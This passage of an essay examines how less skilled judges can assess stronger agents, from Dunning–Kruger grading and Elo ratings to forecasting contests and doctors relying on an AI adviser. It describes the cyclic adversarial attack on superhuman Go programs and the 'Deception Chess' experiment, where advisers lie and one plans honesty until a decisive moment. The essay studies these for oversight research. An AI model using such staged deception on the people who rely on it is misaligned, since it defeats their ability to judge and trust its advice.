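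Children also judge people by traits that have little to do with knowledge. From age four, they favor people who are older, stronger, nicer or more familiar. When two people have been equally accurate, children tend to choose the one who has a native accent or shares their gender. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) tested 96 four- and five-year-olds, who preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, the older children were, the more they sided with the hesitant speaker.

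It isn't clear what children conclude about someone who calls a ball a shoe. According to *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* (2025), a child may judge the person's competence, inferring that he doesn't know many words, or may just form a bad impression of him and trust him less about everything.

A child in this experiment can tell who is right about the ball only because she already knows what a ball is called. So familiar objects let her identify someone who knows less than she does, but not rank two people who both know far more.

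When children don't know the answer themselves, they may judge speakers by how much information they give. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) had 225 children aged four to eleven listen to two speakers talk about things with made-up names. One made claims that were true but empty, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", and the other said that a dibleur is a bird. Even four-year-olds preferred the informative speaker, though they couldn't know whether she was right. When her claims were clearly false, they preferred the other speaker. This is a sensible starting point because people who know a subject usually have more to say about it, but a bluffer can easily exploit it.

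### Grading a better test than one's own

Adults also check other people's answers against what they already know. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) tested how well this works when the other person knows more. In the study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. For each question, they either left the underlined part of a sentence alone or chose one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, the researchers brought back 17 students from the lowest-scoring quarter, who had averaged 9.2 right answers, and 19 from the highest, who had averaged 16.4. Each returning student looked at five classmates' tests and estimated how many answers on each were right. The scores on those five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class's.

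The strong students were better graders. Their grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. Over the five tests, the strong students' errors added up to 9.2 points and the weak students' to 17.4. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 36 graders with five tests each, and the difference in correlations barely reached statistical significance.

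So even the weak students could tell better tests from worse ones to some extent, but they badly misjudged how good each test was. Going by the class's scores, someone who gave every test the class average of 13.3 without reading any would have been off by only about 11 points in total.

The experiment had to come out this way to some extent, because a grammar test measures whether people can recognize correct grammar, and grading someone else's answers is much like taking the test again. Kruger and Dunning accept that being good at grammar or logic mostly means knowing the rules. They expect that people can judge well without performing well when performance also takes physical skill, as with basketball coaches who understand the game but can't dunk.

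Kruger and Dunning also expect people to recognize their limits when they have no idea how to begin a task. Most people know they can't rebuild a car engine, so they have no answer of their own to prefer to the mechanic's. Someone who knows a little about engines does have an answer, and is more likely to wrongly overrule the mechanic.

After grading other students' tests, the students reviewed their own and rated themselves again. The strong students raised their estimate of their percentile from the 70th to the 80th, closer to their actual rank at the 89th. They had known roughly how many questions they got right, but had assumed that their classmates did about as well. The weak students, who had scored at the 10th percentile, put themselves at the 61st before grading and the 65th afterward, a change small enough to be chance. The tests they graded were, on average, much better than their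 own, but reading them did not lead the weak students to lower their estimates.

### Why a perfect test looks average

Dunning and another psychologist, Jeremy Cone, later argued that people find superior answers harder to recognize than inferior ones. In experiments Dunning described in SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, people took a logical reasoning test, then estimated how many of 20 questions other students had answered correctly. They easily spotted a student who got about four right, but they thought a student with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13. An offer of up to $50 for correct estimates did not make them more accurate. They agreed on who the worst students were, but not on who the best were.

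Both results are what we would expect if people count an answer as right when it matches their own. Suppose a judge answers a fraction $q$ of the questions correctly and the student she is grading answers a fraction $s$ correctly. Each question has $k$ options, and people who get it wrong are equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, the judge will on average give the student a score of

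$$qs + \frac{(1-q)(1-s)}{k-1}$$

The first term covers questions that the student and the judge both get right, and the second covers those on which they choose the same wrong answer. If the student answers every question correctly, $s$ is 1 and the judge gives a score of $q$, the judge's own score. If the student guesses at random, $s$ is $1/k$ and the judge gives a score of $1/k$, which is correct whatever the judge's ability.

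With five options per question, a judge who got 12.9 of 20 right would therefore give 12.9 to the perfect test and 4 to the random one. Students averaged 12.9 on the 20-question logic test in one of Kruger and Dunning's original experiments. The close match with Dunning's later result may be partly luck, since the later judges were different people and may have scored differently. But the arithmetic shows how a judge can be accurate about bad work and still fail to recognize excellent work.

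A judge who grades like this can never rate anyone above herself, because she gives the highest score to a test identical to her own. This may be why the weak students in the grammar experiment didn't lower their opinion of themselves.

The judge also sees the differences between other people as smaller than they are. If two students' scores on a five-option test differ by six points, a judge who got 16.4 of 20 right would see a gap of about 4.7 points, and one who got 9.2 right would see a gap of about 2. If both students get everything the judge knows right and differ only on questions she gets wrong, she gives the better student a slightly *lower* score, because the other student sometimes shares her mistakes. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that levels far above one's own blur together, at least for a judge who sees only answers.

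A judge who can learn the reasoning behind the answers may do better. In another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, 140 students tried ten logic problems about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The lowest quarter got an average of 0.3 right but thought they had got 5.5. Half of all the students then spent about ten minutes learning to solve such problems, and then everyone marked their own answers as right or wrong. In the lowest quarter, students who had taken the lesson judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. The lesson would presumably have helped them grade a classmate's answers too. But these problems are unusually easy to teach because one method solves them all, and a ten-minute lesson would not do the same for grammar or surgery.

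*On Identifying Human Capital*, a review by Dunning, suggests that organizations have trouble recognizing their most expert members. The experiments support this only where managers have no results to go by, such as sales figures.

### What the critics dispute

The best-known finding from the 1999 experiments is the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate their own ability the most. Critics argue that much of this pattern is regression to the mean, a statistical effect that also complicated the Strasbourg monkeys' results. People's estimates of their own scores are only loosely related to their real scores, so the lowest scorers will on average guess too high and the highest scorers too low.

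Scientific American illustrates the point with the 20-question logic test. The lowest quarter of students got about 10 right and the highest quarter about 17, but both groups guessed they had got about 14. If every student had guessed 14, the weak students would have been four too high and the strong ones three too low, even though neither group had any insight into its own performance. This is close to what happened, as the correlations between students' scores and their estimates of their ability and performance ranged from 0.05 to 0.19, and none was statistically significant.

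The critics also point to the *better-than-average effect*, most people's tendency to rate themselves above average. It raises everyone's estimate of their rank, which makes the weak students look more deluded and the strong ones more accurate. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) also discusses experiments by Burson and colleagues, who found that the pattern can reverse on tasks that feel hard, because everyone then rates themselves low and the most skilled are the furthest off.

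Dunning replies that calling the pattern regression only renames it and doesn't explain why people's estimates are so loosely related to their scores. Imperfect tests could be one reason, since some of the lowest scorers were just unlucky that day. But when his team corrected for this, the weakest students overestimated themselves almost as much as before. Offering $100 for an exact estimate didn't make people more accurate, and nobody won the money. In *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning complains that critics overlook the established methods of correcting for imperfect tests.

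The correction accounts for students who scored low through bad luck, but it doesn't show that weak students judge their own performance less accurately than strong ones. The card problems are better evidence for that, because weak students who were taught the skill also learned how badly they had done. In the lowest quarter, those who took the lesson cut their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0.

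These criticisms don't undermine the grammar-grading result. Regression to the mean is a problem when researchers sort people by their scores and then compare those same scores with people's guesses about them. In the grading experiment, Kruger and Dunning sorted students by their own scores but measured how accurately they graded *other* people's tests. Any students who landed in the wrong group by luck would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the real difference. The better-than-average effect doesn't apply either, because the students were not rating themselves.

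Regression to the mean is a more serious concern for the finding that people rated a perfect test as average. An unsure judge will reasonably guess near the middle, and nobody can overestimate a perfect score. But guessing near the middle should also make people overrate the worst tests, and Dunning reports that people recognized how bad those were. The idea that people judge a test by counting the answers that match their own explains both findings.

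### Finding experts by agreement

A whole group's answers may be a better standard for a weak judge to use than her own. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to find the most accurate people in a group without knowing any of the right answers. The judge collects everyone's answers to the same yes-or-no questions, which she doesn't need to understand, and picks the people who agree most with the others.

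Two people agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability $a$, the other is right with probability $b$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose the others are right 60% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time agrees with them in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases, while someone who is right only 60% of the time agrees with them in 52%. So the more accurate person agrees with the others more often. If the others are right only 40% of the time, the more accurate person agrees with them less often.

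| How often the others are right | Agreement of a person right 90% of the time | Agreement of a person right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

The gap between two people's agreement rates equals the gap between their accuracies multiplied by $2b-1$, where $b$ is the accuracy of the others. The factor is positive when the others do better than chance, zero when they are guessing, and negative when they do worse. The judge can't tell from the answers alone which situation she is in, because if everyone swapped yes and no on every question, all the agreement rates would stay the same. She has to know from elsewhere that the group is right more often than not.

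The 58% and 52% are also too close together to tell the two people apart by comparing each with one colleague over 25 cases, since chance would move each figure by about ten points. Averaging over many colleagues removes most of this noise. Kurvers and colleagues found that 20 to 30 decisions were enough in practice. They tested the method on four sets of data in which they knew the right answers:

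| People | Questions | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 pairs of cities (which is larger?) | 0.84 |

Accurate people gave similar answers, while inaccurate people made mistakes on different questions. A hospital manager who can't read a mammogram could therefore get a fair idea of which radiologists are better by comparing their readings. The patients choosing a surgeon couldn't get as good an idea of which surgeons were better from published death rates.

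The method can fail when people copy one another, as Goldman's disciples do, because they agree whether or not they are right. Suppose six of ten forecasters give identical answers, copied from one of them, and are right 60% of the time. The other four work independently and are right 90% of the time. Each of the six agrees with the rest of the group 81% of the time on average, while each of the other four does so 66% of the time. The method would pick the copyists, even though the ten forecasters' average accuracy is 72%. It could fail in the same way with AI models that share the same mistakes. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if some people's answers are more closely correlated than others', but they found no sign of this in their four datasets.

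### When the expert is in the minority

The method is least useful for someone who knows much more than everyone else. Suppose 70% of the group is right on each of 80 questions, and only 30% is right on each of another 20. A perfect expert agrees with the others 62% of the time. Someone who always gives the majority's answer is right on only 80 questions but agrees with the others 70% of the time, so he scores higher than the expert. In general, nobody can score higher than someone who always sides with the majority. The method can pick out good members of a group, but it penalizes an exceptional one on every question where she is right and most people are wrong. In their own data, Kurvers and colleagues found that agreement was correlated with accuracy only on questions that the majority got right.

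Most people can be confidently wrong about an ordinary question. Dunning's team asked people in which US season the Earth is closest to the sun. People were about 80% sure of their answers, but most said summer and only 15% correctly said winter. An astronomer in that group would have disagreed with most of the others, who would have felt sure she was wrong.

Their confidence would not have helped an outsider either. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) paired people who had never met and, on each question, took the answer of the more confident member. This did better than relying on the better member alone on questions that most people got right, but worse on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat's explanation is that people feel confident about answers that most others would also give, whether or not those answers are right. Confidence and agreement therefore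 tend to fail on the same questions, so a judge has less evidence than she might think when both favor the same answer.

Kurvers and colleagues mention a possible remedy by Prelec and others, looking for the answer that is more popular than people predict. Someone who knows the answer is winter probably also knows most people will say summer, while someone who says summer may not expect anyone to say winter. If people predict on average that 5% will say winter and 15% actually do, the surplus suggests that winter is the informed answer. This can work when a minority is informed, but if only one person in a large group knows the answer, the surplus will be too small to notice.

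## Chess programs and forecasters ranked by results

Judging people by how often they agree with others penalizes a lone expert whenever most people are wrong. Ranking chess players by results avoids this, because a player can win with a move that everyone else thinks is foolish. So spectators who would lose to a chess program every time can still rank it against other programs just by knowing who won. Similarly, Yudkowsky could expect Kasparov to win without foreseeing his moves.

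Chess organizers turn results into a ranking with the *Elo system*, which gives every player a number. If a player's rating is $D$ points higher than her opponent's, her expected score for the game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Two players with the same rating should each score 0.5 on average. A lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points raises it to 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

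After each game, a player gains points if she scored higher than the formula predicted and loses points if she scored lower. In a common version, the change is 20 times the difference between her actual and expected scores, so beating an equal earns her 10 points and beating someone 400 points below her earns 1.8. These updates let the ratings track players as they improve or decline. With a larger multiplier, ratings would reflect real changes sooner but would also be more affected by luck. Hospital statisticians face the same trade-off when they decide how many years of a surgeon's results to pool.

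Large gaps in strength are hard to measure directly because the stronger player wins nearly every game. If one player is 1,200 points stronger than another and they play 300 games without a draw, the stronger one will win all 300 about three times in four. A clean sweep is just as compatible with a gap of 2,000 points. A better method is to find two players of intermediate strength, spaced about 400 points apart, and play 100 games between each pair of neighbors. Under the formula, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so three such steps give odds of a thousand to one, which corresponds to 1,200 points. The standard error of the total would be only about 105 points.

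Chains like this answer Yudkowsky's worry that people can't distinguish levels far above their own. A beginner can't tell a master from a grandmaster, but she can read a results table that connects her to both. The chain works only if strength is a single quantity, so that anyone who beats a strong player would also beat the players he beats.

### Engines, champions and teams

In 2014 Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882, the highest any human had achieved. Rating lists for chess programs, or *engines*, put the best above 3500. At face value, a gap of over 600 points means Carlsen at his peak would score fewer than 3 points in 100 games against one. This estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. According to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, comparing the best human with an engine stopped being relevant after 2005.

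The best engines are now hard to rank because they make so few mistakes that most games between them would be drawn. If every game were drawn, their ratings would be equal even if their abilities differed. Similarly, death rates can't distinguish between surgeons whose patients hardly ever die. According to The Spectator, the organizers of the Top Chess Engine Championship make draws less likely by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions.

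It is less clear whether a person can still improve an engine's play. In the 2000s, organizers held *freestyle* tournaments, in which people could consult any programs they liked. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes a study that used the engine Rybka 3 to analyze both games from these events and games that programs played alone. Grading moves this way requires a judge about as good as the players, and Rybka 3, released in 2008, is far weaker than today's engines.

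*Playing Chess With the Devil*, an essay on freestyle chess, explains how a weak human might help two strong programs by choosing between their moves when they disagree. Suppose each program errs in 1% of positions, independently of the other. In about 2% of positions, one is right and the other wrong. If the human picks the right one half the time, the team still errs in 1% of positions, no better than one program alone. If she picks it 60% of the time, the team errs in about 0.8%. But a superhuman program has chosen the wrong move in each of these positions, so it's doubtful that a weak player would do better than chance. She might do worse if the right move looks strange.

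Teams of a person and an engine still compete mainly in correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and think for days about a move. ChessBase describes research into openings there as a collaboration between person and engine. Both sides have engines, so these games compare one team with another rather than a team with an engine alone. At the top level, most games end in draws. There is no good recent evidence that teams still beat the best engines. Any advantage they have is probably too small to beat an engine that can hold a draw from almost any sound position.

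### What a rating hides

A rating summarizes how an agent does against the opponents it usually meets, so it can miss serious weaknesses that other opponents could exploit. In the board game Go, programs have played far better than any human for several years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

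The attackers won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. In the most effective attack, called *cyclic*, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it can no longer save the stones. The same attack beat other superhuman programs that the attackers had never trained against. Human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help and could then beat superhuman programs consistently.

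By the Elo formula, a player who scores 97% against an opponent is about 600 points stronger. KataGo beats the best humans and these attackers beat KataGo, but a competent human would presumably beat the attackers easily, since they don't play well. No set of ratings could represent all three results, because ratings rank all players in a single order.

A spectator who ranked KataGo above every human was still right about ordinary games. She would have been wrong only if she inferred that KataGo could handle every position a human can. Watching more games between strong players would not have corrected her, because strong players rarely steer toward the positions KataGo mishandles. Wang and colleagues found the weakness by searching for it.

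KataGo's developers trained it to resist the attack, but the weakness persisted. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three repairs. They trained programs on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, trained them through repeated rounds against new attackers, and changed the design of the neural network. Some of the repaired programs withstood the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with new versions of the cyclic attack. So a program that survives every known attack may have learned to resist only those attacks. Such a problem should be easier to fix in Go than in most settings, because the rules are fixed and the programs are already strong.

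### Weak players with strong advisers

In *Deception Chess*, a LessWrong user called Zane describes an informal experiment in which a weak player plays against an engine and gets advice from three stronger players. One adviser wants him to win and the other two secretly want him to lose, so unlike a spectator, he can lose the game by misjudging them. Participants on Chess.com were told that the idea came from AI research, where a person might one day have to tell good advice from bad when it comes from a potentially malicious AI.

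In the first game, the player, Alex, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the American rating scale. His advisers were around 1500 to 1600, and Zane estimated the engine at 1200 to 1300. Under the Elo formula, Alex alone should have scored about 0.09 against such an engine, and one of his advisers about 0.85. Alex won, but when Zane asked him afterward who had been honest, he gave a 70% probability to one of the liars.

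Alex focused on judging moves rather than people. He took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good, avoided risky positions, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones himself. This worked partly because the liars gave him a lot of good advice. Aphyer, the liar he trusted, had planned to be almost entirely honest until a decisive moment, but the engine played so badly that no such moment came.

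Luck also helped Alex. All three advisers thought the same queen move was best, but Aphyer wanted to steer Alex away from it, so he made up a concern that the queen would get trapped. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. Later analysis showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so by believing the lie, Alex avoided a move that might have lost the game. Near the end, Alex turned down a sacrifice because it looked like a trick, though Zane, the honest adviser, believed it would win.

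The second game had the opposite result. The player, Max, was new to chess, while his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He was sure, correctly, that one adviser, Blake, was lying. But when his time was running out, he captured a rook on Blake's suggestion, even as the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. He was checkmated twelve moves later. The advisers couldn't discuss lines more than a move or two deep with him, so they argued from general principles instead, and the honest adviser had trouble showing why his principles were better.

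Alex misjudged the advisers and won, while Max spotted a liar and lost. Two games, both against weak engines, are little evidence of how often a weaker player can get good results from suspect advisers, but they do show that identifying the liar is neither necessary nor enough for winning. Even knowing that Blake lied, Max still had to judge each suggestion, because liars also recommend good moves.

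Results did little to help either player judge the advisers. A bad suggestion may do no harm until ten moves later, when other people's advice has also shaped the position. An adviser who plans to lie only at a critical move will also have a perfect record before that move.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are easier to credit to the person who made them, because each one is a probability for a question that is eventually answered. The *Brier score* measures how far the probability was from what happened. A forecaster who gives an event probability $p$ scores $(1-p)^2$ if it happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

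Suppose it rains on eight of ten days. A forecaster who says 80% every day averages 0.16. One who says 50% every day averages 0.25, and one who is certain of rain every day averages 0.20, because each of the two mistakes adds a full point to the total. A forecaster who says 95% on the wet days and 10% on the dry ones averages 0.004. Forecasters therefore score better if they know which days will be wet as well as how many.

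If the true chance of rain is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ can expect a score of

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term is the penalty for the weather's unpredictability, which applies to every forecaster. The first is the penalty for being wrong about the chance, and it's zero only if she reports $q$. She therefore has no reason to exaggerate or hedge. The judge can calculate the score from a record of the forecasts and the weather, without knowing any meteorology.

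The first term is small when forecasters are close in skill. Suppose every event in a contest has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better one gains an average of only 0.01 per question, while luck moves the difference between their scores by about 0.09 on each question. They would need about 340 questions before the expected lead was twice its standard error. If the second forecaster said 65% instead, they would need about 1,340, because halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples the number of questions needed.

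Results from a real benchmark show similar uncertainty. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that its best system scored 0.116 on 2,386 questions, with an error range of 0.109 to 0.123. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions gives a narrower range than comparing their separate averages, because the same unexpected outcomes worsen both scores.

### People and programs at Metaculus

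Since 2024, Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, has compared teams of ten professional forecasters with teams of the ten best AI systems, or *bots*. Under its own scoring rule, a difference of zero means the two teams were equally accurate.

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
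| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

In spring 2025, people were still clearly ahead. Metaculus calculated that a lead that large had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising by luck. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026 and was even smaller that summer.

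A near tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The spring contest had 99 questions that both teams answered, and its error range ran from a human lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Judging by the width of that range, it would take about 800 questions to confirm a lead of 1.25 points and almost 19,000 to confirm one of 0.26. About 17 would have been enough to confirm the 20-point lead of 2025. The contests are therefore much less suited to showing who is better now than they were to showing that people were better in 2025.

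Metaculus chose the spring bot team by its results on questions that the professionals didn't answer, so luck on those questions didn't count in the comparison. This avoids the regression to the mean that complicated the Strasbourg monkeys' results. Choosing by results also worked much better than including every bot. In the summer, averaging the forecasts of all 274 bots didn't make up for the many poor ones, and the team trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

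How the two teams compare can also depend on how one counts. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot that spring, but only four of ten did in the summer.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and programs. In September 2026 they took the top two places. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) calls this the first win by an AI. In the spring Cup, people had come first and second and an AI third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On August 20, a bot was leading the summer Cup, with people in second and third place (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

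The Cup had only about fifty questions, so its exact order depends a lot on luck. In the example of the 70% and 60% forecasters, the better one would finish ahead in only about 78% of fifty-question contests. Bots taking the top two places is weak evidence that they are better than the best people, but good evidence that they are close to them in skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using different questions. *Superforecasters* are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

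### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

A judge may want to test whether a single forecaster knows anything, rather than rank several. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a strategic forecaster who knows nothing can pass a wide range of such tests. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result.

One test compares Bob's average forecast with how often the event happened. If it rained on 30% of days, his forecasts should average about 30%. Bob can pass by keeping a running total of his forecasts minus the number of rainy days. On the first day, when the total is zero, he says 50%. After that, he says rain is certain when the total is negative and impossible when it's positive. This keeps the total within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency, whatever the weather.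 But if wet and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is completely wrong.

Alice could switch to a stricter test, such as *calibration*, which checks that it rains on about 30% of the days when Bob says 30%, and likewise for every other number. An ignorant forecaster can pass that too. The theorem covers every test that meets two conditions:

- Someone who reports the true probabilities will pass with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever process produces the outcomes.
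- The verdict depends only on the forecasts Bob has actually made and the outcomes so far.

For any such test, Bob can choose his forecasts, partly at random, in a way that lets him pass with probability as close as he likes to $1-\varepsilon$. This method works for every possible sequence of outcomes, however long. Bob has to know the test in advance, but he doesn't have to know anything about the weather.

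The reason is clearest if we treat the test as a game in which nature picks the weather and Bob tries to pass. If Bob knew the probabilities nature was using, he could report them and pass, because the test has to pass a true expert whatever the world is like. So Bob has a winning reply to any strategy of nature's that he knows. By the *minimax theorem*, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, he then also has a randomized strategy that does almost as well against anything nature might do. Alice's requirement that the test pass every true expert therefore lets a false one pass too.

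*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended the theorem to tests whose verdict is based on an infinite record. The theorem holds for practically any test that someone could write down, as long as a true expert always passes.

Alice has several ways out. She can give up the first condition by ruling out some theories of the weather in advance. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2006) shows that even mild restrictions can allow her to expose a false expert with a limited amount of data. She can also give up the second condition by making Bob state his whole theory at the start, including what he would predict after every possible run of weather, so that she can use his predictions for runs that never happened. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass.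 But forecasters seldom publish a complete theory, and the 2006 paper also shows that Bob can keep up a false reputation for any number of periods he chooses in advance.

A more practical solution is to compare Bob with another forecaster. Suppose Carol knows the true chance of rain each day, and neither sees the other's forecast before making their own. By the formula for expected Brier scores, Bob's expected score is $d^2$ worse than Carol's on a day when his forecast is off by $d$. Let $S$ be the sum of these squared errors. Carol's total lead has an expected value of $S$ and a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{S}$. If Bob is off by 20 percentage points on each of 100 days, $S$ is 4, so Carol's expected lead is at least two standard deviations. Over many days, Bob can keep up with Carol only if his forecasts stay close to the true chances, which requires him to know something about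 the weather.

Bob's trick fails here because his result depends on Carol's forecasts, which he doesn't know. If he could see them, he would copy them, so Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A comparison also needs at least one informed forecaster, because one of two ignorant forecasters will still win, and a judge who looked only at the ranking could mistake the winner for an expert.

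### Answers that nobody can score yet

None of these methods works until the answers are known. By November 2026, Alexander considered AI systems at least as good as top human forecasters on ordinary questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). He thought the open problem was how far their success carries over to less ordinary questions, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, no one can ever score that forecast. A forecast about 2060 can be scored, but too late for someone who has to act on it now.

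A judge who can't tell whether any single answer is correct can still look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing AI systems against logical rules that people understand. For example, the probability that a candidate wins and the probability that she doesn't must add up to 100%. If a system gives 60% for the first and 55% for the second, the errors in its two answers must total at least 15 percentage points. The judge can work this out without knowing anything about the election, but can't tell which answer is worse.

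Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in all three areas they tested. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI system deciding bail cases granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to his criminal record.

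These checks can reveal errors, but passing them doesn't show that an answer is right. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the check on elections perfectly by saying 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite. A contradiction gives the judge a reason to doubt those particular answers and look for better evidence about them, but not to replace them with her own, since the chess engine that contradicted itself would still beat her.

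## People deciding when to rely on an AI's answer

Chess ratings and forecasting scores show which agent is better on average, but a person using an AI has to decide whether to accept a particular answer, usually before anyone can score it. Calibrated deference requires her to compare the AI's chance of being right about this question with her own, given everything she knows about the case. Even if she does this perfectly, she can still end up with a wrong answer.

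Suppose she is right on 60% of questions and the AI on 85%. If she always defers, she scores 85%. If she overrides the AI on a random 20% of questions, she scores 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. More generally, suppose she overrides it on a fraction $s$ of questions, and on those questions she is right at rate $h_s$ and the AI at rate $a_s$. Her score is then

$$0.85 + s\,(h_s - a_s)$$

so overriding pays only where she is right more often than the AI. If she could pick out 20% of questions on which the AI is right only half the time, and she still got 60% of those right, her score would rise to 87%.

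She can't identify such questions just by noticing that she disagrees with the AI. Suppose every question is yes-or-no, and she and the AI make mistakes independently. Only the AI will be right on 34% of the questions and only she will be right on 9%, so when they disagree, she is right about one time in five. If she could always tell which of them was right when they disagreed, she would score 94%.

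An AI's confidence can sometimes help people decide when to rely on its answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They ran the AI checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Using the human answers for those sentences raised total accuracy to 89.3%. That gain of 1.6 points equals people's 10.8-point lead on those sentences multiplied by the sentences' 14.6% share of the total. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best, which slightly inflates the result,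 but a range of other cutoffs also raised accuracy.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider mix of tasks and gained almost nothing. They compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Even on the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for unaided people. Low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for everyone. The best rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's added 0.4 points to the model's accuracy, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

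### Doctors with an AI adviser

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured over-reliance and under-reliance in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following breakdown of their 736 first answers:

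| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

Doctors failed to adopt CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right (under-reliance), and gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 cases where only they were right (over-reliance). Both rates were about 35%, but the doctors missed more than three times as many right answers through under-reliance because CORA was right more often. A doctor who always accepted CORA's answer would have scored 87.5%, better than the doctors did with its help, and one who chose perfectly between the two answers would have scored 94%. These were exam-style questions, though, and always accepting an AI's answer could be much riskier with real patients.

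The doctors relied heavily on the citations. Each said whether any of the cited sources supported CORA's answer. When only CORA was right, the doctors adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they saw support and 34% of the time if they didn't. When only the doctor was right, the doctor kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. It was reasonable to use the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the doctors lost their best sign that it was wrong. The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been quicker to see support in its sources.

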